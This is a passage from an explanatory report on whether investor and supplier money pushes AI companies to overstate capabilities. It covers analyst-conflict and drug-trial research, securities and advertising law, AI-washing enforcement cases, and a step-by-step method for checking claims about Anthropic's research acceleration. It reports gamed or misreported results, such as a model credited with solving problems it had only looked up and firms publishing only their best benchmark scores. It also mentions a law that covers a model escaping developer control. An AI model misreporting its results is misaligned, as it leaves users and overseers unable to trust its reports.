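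Investors may be growing less impressed by companies that mention AI. State of AI also quotes data from the data company FactSet showing that, in the first ten weeks of 2026, shares in companies that had mentioned AI on their latest calls rose 1.5%, compared with 5.6% for the rest. The comparison doesn't adjust for industry, so the gap could simply reflect weak share performance in the industries where companies mention AI most.

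The two versions of Li's study have different longer-run results. In the poster, the gain from AI talk turns into a 1.9% loss within a year, but in the paper, AI talk is still associated with higher returns after a year, except at companies that did no AI hiring. It's therefore unclear whether investors eventually punish AI talk in general or only talk that isn't backed by hiring.

None of this research is about companies that build large AI models. Li excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. Looking for a gap between talk and investment also wouldn't help assess the claims of OpenAI or Anthropic. Both invest enormous sums in AI, and the doubt is whether their AI will do what they say it will.

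The findings about motive apply better to AI developers, because these companies sell many shares. But any company that needs investors has this motive, so Li's results don't show that money from a chip maker has a separate effect on what companies claim.

### Analysts whose banks had a stake

A bank analyst recommending shares that the bank has just helped to sell is a closer parallel to a supplier praising its customer. When a company goes public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee and hopes to earn more from the same client later. Analysts at banks without that tie also follow the company, so researchers can compare their recommendations with those of the underwriter's analysts. Researchers lack such a comparison for AI.

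*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. It found 214 "buy" recommendations in the companies' first year on the market, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. The table shows average share-price changes relative to companies of similar size.

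| Period | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| 12 months from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the shares that independent analysts had recommended were 18 percentage points ahead. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

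Shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than shares recommended by other analysts, even though underwriters examine a company closely before they sell its shares and their analysts might be expected to know more. The underwriters weren't simply bad at picking shares, because 12 of the 14 main banks did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares whose price had been falling, when their clients most needed the help.

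The size of the gap still doesn't show how much the analysts slanted their opinions. A company may choose a bank because the bank's analyst already admires it, in which case the optimism is sincere and came before the fee. Developers and suppliers could pair up in the same way, since a chip maker that expects AI to transform the economy is more likely to invest in a developer that expects the same.

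Researchers also disagree about whether such optimism misleads investors. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, used a broader measure of conflict that included the wish to win future clients. They too found that analysts with larger conflicts were more optimistic, especially in the late 1990s. But investors seemed to allow for this, and returns over the following year didn't depend on the size of the conflict. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicts even helped the market, because a bank's enthusiasm conveyed good inside news that a company couldn't state openly without risking a lawsuit. That's possible in some cases, but it's hard to reconcile with the poor returns in Michaely and Womack's sample.

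There is good evidence that financial ties are associated with more favourable opinions, but mixed evidence on whether they mislead investors. Investors in AI may find it harder to judge how much to discount such opinions, because the terms of guarantees and compute contracts are often secret, whereas anyone could look up which bank had underwritten a company's shares. Many claims about AI also can't be tested within a year, as a share recommendation can.

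### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship far more thoroughly, because most trials have a declared funder and there are many trials of similar treatments to compare. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this research for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. Their review included 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

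Lundh and colleagues found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 50 of 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, so careless methods don't explain the difference in results. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, much as an AI developer can choose a benchmark that favors its model. A sponsor can also leave bad results unpublished. But some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work.

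*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding, an odds ratio of 2.9. The cause is again unclear, because companies may influence trials more when they are the only funder, or may be more willing to pay for the whole trial when they are confident of the result.

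The evidence from medicine is a useful guide to AI test scores, because a developer, like the sponsor of a medical trial, pays to test its own product. It is of little use for judging forecasts. The 27% figure can't serve as an estimate for AI, because most AI tests lack the safeguards of medical trials, such as public registration before the trial starts. Researchers could do a comparable study of AI by collecting every case in which a developer and an independent group ran the same benchmark on the same model, and counting how often the developer's score was higher. The conflicting scores for o3 on FrontierMath would be one of many pairs, with a note that the model changed between the two tests.

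### Google, which pays its own way

Another approach is to compare developers with different funding sources. Google's parent, Alphabet, funds most of its AI work with profits from its other businesses. It planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If circular financing were the main cause of bold claims, Google's claims should be more modest than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

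In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI wasn't noticeably speeding up the company's AI research overall. A few weeks later, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

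The estimates for Google and Anthropic may differ because the companies were progressing at different rates, or because Google measured something different. The difference is not good evidence that Anthropic, whose suppliers are also investors, was exaggerating while Google, which uses its own money, was honest. The estimate for Anthropic came from an outside evaluator with access to internal data, and METR had criticised Anthropic for understating the acceleration.

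Google's message then changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build better AI) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose AI makes Google's researchers 50% more productive, but each further improvement now takes 50% more work. Progress continues at the old speed:

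1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.

The report's claim that nothing had accelerated and Kavukcuoglu's claim that AI was a major factor would both be right, because progress would have slowed by a third without AI. The coding figures are consistent with this. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

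Even so, the emphasis is very different. The model in the report, Argon, did improve a lot. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an outside assessment by Artificial Analysis, scored it at 53 on an index combining several benchmarks, up from 30 for Google's previous model above its smaller Flash range. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported in October 2026 that Google credited Argon's above-trend performance to more compute and organisational investment. By late November, Google's AI chief was giving much of the credit for recent gains to AI itself.

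Google's funding didn't change in those weeks, so it can't explain the shift, but the difference in audience can. A company has reason to make modest claims in a safety report, since a large acceleration may oblige it to add safeguards. An executive interviewed just after the launch of four new models has good reason to make progress sound exciting. New evidence could also have changed Kavukcuoglu's mind, though the company would have had to gather it quickly.

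Google is an imperfect comparison because it both supplies and invests in Anthropic, so it gains from optimism about AI regardless of who pays for Gemini.

### How the forecasts turned out

If financial interest made executives too optimistic, their forecasts should come true late more often than early. Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was too early for most companies. But Anthropic had money at stake when it forecast how much compute it would need, and its estimate was too low, although that forecast was about demand rather than capability.

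People without a product to sell have also often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score a year later on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small non-profit group published in 2025, had a timeline that many readers thought was wildly fast. Mowshowitz writes that METR's estimate for Anthropic puts events several months ahead of that scenario.

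These examples show that even a bold forecast can underestimate what happens, but they can't tell us whether executives tend to overestimate or underestimate, because people remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. A fair assessment would need a complete list of dated predictions, and no such list for AI executives seems to be in common use.

A record of executives' forecasts would be misleading if it counted only the events that have already happened. Suppose executives forecast that ten events would each happen within two years. Three years later, five have happened, on average three months early, and five haven't. Averaging only the five that happened would make the executives look slightly too cautious, even though the other five forecasts are already at least a year late.

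### Other reasons for optimism

Sincere belief, as well as financial interest, could make AI executives sound optimistic. The two are hard to tell apart because either could lead an executive to raise money and order more compute. Private documents would help. If an executive told investors to expect AGI in two years but told colleagues to expect it in ten, sincere belief couldn't explain the difference.

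**Who founds an AI company** matters too. Suppose that many equally well-informed people estimate when AGI will arrive. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of eight years, and only people who expect AGI before 2032 think it worth starting a company to build it. About 16% of the group qualify. Their average estimate is

2040 − 1.525 × 8 ≈ 2028.

The founders' forecasts are then 12 years earlier than the group's average, although nobody has lied or responded to a financial incentive. If the group as a whole is well calibrated, the founders are far too optimistic.

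Circular financing could expose the public to more optimism about AI even if every executive said exactly what they would have said anyway. When suppliers fund the most optimistic founders, those founders can build larger companies and reach more people than cautious founders with smaller budgets. A study that followed individual companies before and after a deal would not detect this effect.

Competition for staff gives AI companies another reason to sound confident. Researchers want to work where the next breakthrough will happen, and many take part of their pay in shares. This pressure applies to Google as much as to Anthropic, so it could explain why companies with very different funding make similar claims. It probably explains their forecasts better than it explains their test scores, because experienced researchers are hard to fool about how well a model works today.

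Finally, AI has improved very quickly, and a developer whose models keep getting better should make bolder claims. This explains much of the change in companies' claims since 2022. It is a weaker explanation for specific exaggerations, such as an announcement that a model had solved problems when it had only looked up the solutions.

These explanations differ most in what they predict about timing. If claims follow real progress, they should rise with independent test scores. An optimistic founder should sound much the same from year to year. Only a financial motive gives a company a particular reason to sound more confident just before it sells shares and less confident afterwards. Li's result about share sales is therefore the most useful evidence here, even though it comes from companies that don't build AI models.

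## What the law requires of claims made to investors and the public

Companies have the most reason to exaggerate just before they sell shares, which is also when US law is strictest. No special federal rules govern what a company may tell investors about its AI, so the ordinary rules on fraud and advertising apply. Under those rules, the legal consequences of a false statement depend a great deal on where the company publishes it.

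### Facts, praise and forecasts

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by leaving something out, in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An investor who sues under this rule has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused a loss. The SEC can also punish a company that was only careless, if it was selling shares at the time.

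If a software company says its AI answers 80% of customer requests without human help when the true figure is 30%, it has made a false statement of fact that is almost certainly material. If the company instead calls its AI "world-class", a court would probably treat this as puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The boundary isn't always obvious. In a suit against Upstart, a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers, a federal judge in 2023 dismissed claims over some statements as puffery but let investors pursue claims over more specific statements that its model outperformed traditional credit scores.

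A company therefore takes more legal risk by publishing a number than by boasting, which is a reason to give the number more weight.

A 1995 law gives forecasts special protection, usually called the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. A listed company that labels a forecast as such, and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, is generally safe from private suits over it. Even if the company omits the warnings, an investor who sues has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. If an executive says "our AI handles most requests today and will handle all of them by 2028", the safe harbour can protect the prediction but not the statement about today. The safe harbour doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case, and it excludes initial public offerings and companies that don't yet file public reports.

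### The same claim in five places

| Where the claim appears | Main legal risk | Does the safe harbour cover forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast remark | Fraud suit, if the speaker lied or was reckless and investors lost money | Yes, for a listed company |
| Company blog post | The same, plus an advertising case if the post promotes a product | Yes, for a listed company, but only against investors |
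| Private fundraising deck | Fraud suit, SEC case or prosecution | Not for a private company |
| Quarterly report | Fraud suit; executives also have to certify the report | Yes, outside the financial statements |
| IPO prospectus | Investors can recover losses even if the company made an honest mistake | No |

Shareholders in a listed company can sue over an executive's remarks on a podcast they never heard, because courts presume that the share price reflected those remarks. Investors in a private company have to show that they themselves relied on the remarks. Most people who hear a forecast about AGI buy neither shares nor a product, and they usually can't sue.

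A prospectus is different because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, the company is liable to people who bought the shares, however careful it was. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's prospectus had contained a false claim about its models, and its shares had fallen from the offer price of $83 to $70 when the truth came out. If every buyer in the offering still held the shares and sued, the claims would come to

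956 million × ($83 − $70) ≈ $12.4 billion.

Anthropic could reduce what it owes by proving that part of the fall in its share price had another cause. But a risk of that size explains much of the careful wording in its filing. It also makes a statement in the filing, such as the one about AI speeding up the company's research, better evidence than the same words in an interview.

A public filing doesn't mean that the government has checked the claims in it. The cover of Anthropic's first public filing states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that suggesting otherwise is a crime.

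A company preparing an IPO also has to limit its publicity outside the prospectus. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the interview to its prospectus, which exposed it to liability for what they had said. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants looser limits, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to allow more ordinary business communications around the time of an offering. If the SEC adopts the proposal, investors may hear more claims about what a company's AI can do in such communications just before a share sale. To win a lawsuit over those claims, they would have to prove more than a mistake.

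### What the SEC has punished

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases over AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated statements about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it used its clients' data to make AI predictions. Delphia had collected data but never put it into an AI system, according to PLANADVISER. It paid $225,000. Another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

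Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had presented another company's technology as its own. It also found that, after Presto began using its own system, the company claimed to have eliminated human order-taking, though most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's poor finances and its cooperation.

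Individuals have faced harsher penalties. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case of Kubient, which claimed in its IPO documents, without data to support it, that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

Prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. He had raised over $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Saniger allegedly told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases by itself with a success rate of 93% to 97%, while contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. The government alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and his criminal case had a status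 conference scheduled for November 2026. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial. Companies in earlier cases settled without admitting anything, so courts have said little about when exaggeration becomes fraud.

Nate was a private company. Private investors don't get Section 11's protection, but the fraud rules still apply to what founders tell them. Nisli (2026) argues that the AI label has become a "pricing mechanism" in venture capital.

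In one of the newest cases, the start-up GenesisAI settled with the SEC in August 2026. The main allegations concerned projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). In its complaint (2026), the SEC also accused GenesisAI of carelessly telling investors that it had partnerships when it had only signed non-binding memoranda. Nvidia and OpenAI avoided that problem by calling their $100 billion plan a letter of intent.

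A misleading demonstration can also be expensive. In 2021, the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million to settle charges that partly concerned a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

These cases were comparatively easy because they depended on facts about the present that a regulator could establish from company records. The regulator did not need to evaluate a model to find out that people in a call centre were doing its work. A case about an unrepresentative benchmark score would be harder, because it would require expert witnesses and the company would probably have published some kind of caveat.

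The SEC may still take on harder cases. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters mentioned investors' worries about circular deals but didn't link the SEC's work to any particular company or deal.

### Advertising to customers

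The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell customers. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Holland & Knight (2026) review Operation AI Comply, a group of FTC cases that began in September 2024. In one, DoNotPay paid $193,000 after advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer.

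In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests on general writing had found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. Of the FTC's cases, this is the closest to a disputed benchmark score, because Workado had built the detector with academic writing and then sold it for all kinds of text. National Law Review's *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025, Targeting Overstated AI Claims* (2026) reports at least 12 such FTC cases over AI claims that year, but it is a paid press release and so a weak source for the count.

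The payments are small partly because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also took away the agency's main way of getting customers' money back through the courts.

### Lawsuits over Siri

The largest payment so far may come from Apple, which reached a $250 million settlement with customers over its claims about AI features. In June 2024 Apple announced a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and then advertised the new features with the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it delayed them indefinitely. The Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026) reports that an advertising self-regulator, the National Advertising Division, also objected to Apple's claim that some AI features were "available now". The division's decisions aren't binding, but Holland & Knight note that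 regulators and lawyers for customers can cite them.

Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle the customers' lawsuit, without admitting fault. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* reports that about 36 million devices are eligible for payments of $25 to $95 each. Even at $25, the money would cover only 10 million devices before legal fees, so the settlement depends on most owners not claiming. The judge has given preliminary approval, and MacRumors (2026) reports that a final hearing is due on 24 February 2027.

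The shareholders' lawsuit is separate from this settlement and unresolved, though some early reports described the settlement as one with shareholders. South Korea's National Pension Service, which leads the lawsuit, alleges that Apple barely had a working prototype when it announced the features and that it used mock-up videos, according to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz. Apple replies that there is no proof its executives knew at the time that the features would be significantly late, as MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reports. Apple has asked the judge to dismiss the case, and no ruling appears to be public yet.

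What executives knew matters much more in the shareholders' case than in the customers' case, which is one reason Apple might pay its customers but keep fighting its investors. Neither case has established that Apple's claims were false.

Shareholder suits over AI are becoming more common. InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports 15 in the first half of the year, against 16 in all of 2025. The 15 suits made up 13% of the main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of alleged losses. Those losses measure falls in market value, which can be very large at a big company whether or not anyone lied. Alston & Bird (2026) cite a different count by the consultancy NERA, which had the first half of 2026 already passing the 2025 total. These counts cover more than exaggerated claims about AI. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities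 Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) found 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, some of them over companies' failure to disclose risks from AI.

Circular financing exposes a gap in these rules. Investors may buy a chip maker's shares because one of its customers, an AI developer, made a bold claim. But federal appeals courts in New York and California have ruled that investors generally can't sue one company for misleading statements about itself if they bought shares in another. Nvidia's shareholders could sue Nvidia over its own statements about OpenAI, but they probably couldn't sue OpenAI over OpenAI's statements about itself.

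No regulator appears to have penalised OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for overstating what a large AI model can do. The closest case is probably that of Tesla, whose use of the name "Autopilot" was found misleading by California's motor vehicle department in December 2025. Tesla avoided a suspension of its licence by changing its marketing. The lack of cases against the leading developers is weak evidence that their claims have been accurate, since regulators have mostly pursued small companies whose claims were obviously false.

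### What companies have to disclose about the deals

A listed US company has to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a related party has a material interest. Related parties include its directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. A supplier can easily fall outside this rule. Nvidia owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, and Anthropic has non-voting shares that are held mainly by its strategic partners. A cloud company could therefore own 10% of a developer in non-voting shares, sell it billions of dollars of compute, and not count as a related party under the 5% test.

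Other rules cover some of this gap. Under US accounting standards, a company is also a related party of a business it can significantly influence, so Microsoft, with its 27% stake, is a related party of OpenAI. A company also has to disclose large obligations no matter whom it owes, as Anthropic did with its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Listed companies also have to publish important contracts, but ordinary purchases and sales are generally exempt unless the business depends heavily on them. A compute contract might be routine for Amazon but essential to an AI developer. In that case, only the developer would have to publish it, and only once the developer was a listed company.

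When a company files a contract, it can black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission first, though SEC staff can ask for the full text and challenge the redactions. Amazon redacted one of the triggers for its $35 billion payment to OpenAI, in effect taking the position that the details weren't material to Amazon's shareholders. That may be right, given Amazon's size, even if OpenAI's investors would have found them very important.

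The best official account of such terms is a January 2025 FTC staff report from a competition inquiry. It covers the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and the FTC ordered all five companies to provide information for the inquiry. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers and rights to some of their revenue, with varying degrees of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

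This shows the circular flow was a condition of the deals. The FTC staff worried mainly that the deals could make it harder for rivals to get compute and for developers to change suppliers. They accused nobody of breaking the law and didn't examine whether the deals affected capability claims. Their report came before the large guarantees and warrants of 2025 and 2026.

### False statements about danger

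California forbids certain false claims even if they mislead no investor or customer. Its law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk roughly means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The law also lists which kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

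SB 53 applies when a company understates what a model can do, which investors rarely sue over. But it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public penalty appears to have followed.

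In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have overturned SB 53.

British law is tougher than US federal law on advertising but easier on forecasts in a prospectus. Since April 2025, the UK's competition authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Since January 2026, a company going public in London has been able to mark certain forecasts in its prospectus as protected. Investors who lose money on a protected forecast generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless. EU law puts more of the burden of proof on advertisers. Courts and regulators can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim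 as false if the company can't.

### What companies can still say

An honest forecast isn't legally false just because it turns out to be wrong. Even Section 11 requires investors to show that a prospectus was false or misleading when it took effect. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that a company can mislead investors by leaving out facts that undermine the opinion. If a developer's prospectus predicted AGI by 2028 while its own researchers had told management to expect it in 2035, investors might have a good case. They would have trouble learning about the internal forecast, though, because US courts usually decide whether a securities fraud suit can proceed before investors can demand internal documents.

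Claims that depend on undefined terms, such as "AGI" or "code that AI wrote", are also hard to challenge in court. The FTC can challenge them more easily because it can act if one reasonable interpretation of an advertisement is false, even if another is true.

Developers generally don't have to publish test results that make them look bad. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's main provision on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A developer that tested 20 versions of a model and published only the best score would be safest saying nothing about how it chose that version. If it called the score typical, investors could argue that it misled them. A short qualification, such as Meta's "experimental" label on its Llama 4 score, is often enough to protect the company, even if most readers miss it.

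## How to check a capability claim, step by step

The law forbids half-truths that mislead investors or customers, but companies can keep most of their weak results private, so readers have to do much of the checking themselves. They can check a good deal with seven steps and some public documents. Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its own research is a hard test case because investors and regulators both care about the answer and most of the evidence is inside the company.

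### 1. Restate the claim so that it could be false

Write the claim as one sentence that names the AI system, the task, the comparison and the date. Then write down a result that would prove it wrong. If no result could, as with "our AI is transforming legal work", the claim can't be checked. The claim "By December 2027 our model will review leases with no more errors than a qualified lawyer" would be false if the model made more errors than the lawyer, though someone still has to choose the leases for the test.

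Companies rarely do this for their readers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies are "not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" about risk that others can cleanly verify. Cotra works at METR, the non-profit evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). "Twice as fast" has at least two other meanings. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the test is whether its models are improving at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with the period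 from March 2024 to October 2025.

These comparisons can give different answers from the same facts. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times its old rate, so AI made Anthropic faster by a factor of

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" could therefore be true even if METR is right.

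A testable version of the claim is "On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's models improved at least twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly because of AI." It would be false if a fair measurement showed that they improved only 1.3 times as fast, or if hiring explained most of the change. The phrase about checkable answers is easy to leave out. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds much broader.

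### 2. List what the speaker and its backers gain

One step is to list everyone who profits if people believe the claim, including suppliers that own shares in the company making it, and then everyone who profits if people believe the opposite. The next is to look for a funding round, stock market listing or contract deadline around the same time. Prospectuses and announcements of compute deals usually contain enough information for this.

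Anthropic could gain from reporting either a higher or a lower figure. Investors would probably pay more for a company whose AI helps to build better AI, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would benefit as shareholders and suppliers. The claim also advertises Claude to other companies that employ programmers. But a doubling of progress due to AI would cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives the company a reason to report a figure just below two.

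The timing of a claim relative to a share sale matters too. Anthropic published its August report about two months before it first filed publicly to sell shares. On 10 November, eight days before it priced them, it declared that it had met the threshold. This order fits two explanations. The company may have made modest claims while the safety rule was its main concern and bolder ones just before the sale, or it may have reported honestly as its AI kept improving.

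Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports but now thinks the company uses them to reveal alarming things it didn't have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

### 3. Find the same claim in a legal filing

Search the company's prospectus or latest quarterly report for the same subject, and compare the wording with the interview or blog post. Look for a missing number, an added condition or a change of tense. A prospectus deserves particular weight because the company is liable even for honest errors in it. Private companies file much less, so their safety reports and any documents from lawsuits are the next best sources.

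Anthropic's statements about its research changed several times in three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with a private version that METR read. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the early November version of the prospectus.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
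| August 2026 | Private version | Best estimate just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| Early November 2026 | Prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

The public August wording, "less than two", was accurate but uninformative, because a reader couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that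 those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's November announcement was largely a forecast, although a headline such as "Anthropic meets AI acceleration threshold" would make it sound like a measurement. Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling. In the amended prospectus, it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

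Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred this wording because a sincere expectation is harder for an investor to disprove than a stated fact. The company may also have been unsure what it had observed. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, personally thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

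It also helps to check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" in its contents, so comparing its conclusion with February's requires reading both definitions.

### 4. Read the test conditions

Checking a test score means finding out how many attempts the model had, how much computing it used, whether people helped, and whether it could have seen the answers in training. Companies tend to put these details in footnotes or in a new model's technical report. They can change the score a lot, as when OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath in one test and about 10% in another.

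The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. Take a model that solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If the company gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model will solve

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the problems. This is a reasonable way to score mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. It would be a poor way to score tax returns, because the customer wouldn't know which of the ten to file.

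Counting only consistent success lowers the score. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly every time when each question is repeated and slightly reworded. A customer who saw only the first score would expect wrong answers to about one question in 33, but the model is unreliable on about one in seven.

#### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

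For Anthropic, METR had to measure a trend instead of a single score. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one number, using its own version of an index designed by Epoch AI. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

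METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The choice of models matters as well:

- Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.
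- dprkay treated Anthropic's Mythos models as a one-off jump, followed by steady progress at 1.63 times the old rate, and found that this fitted the data quite well.
- METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

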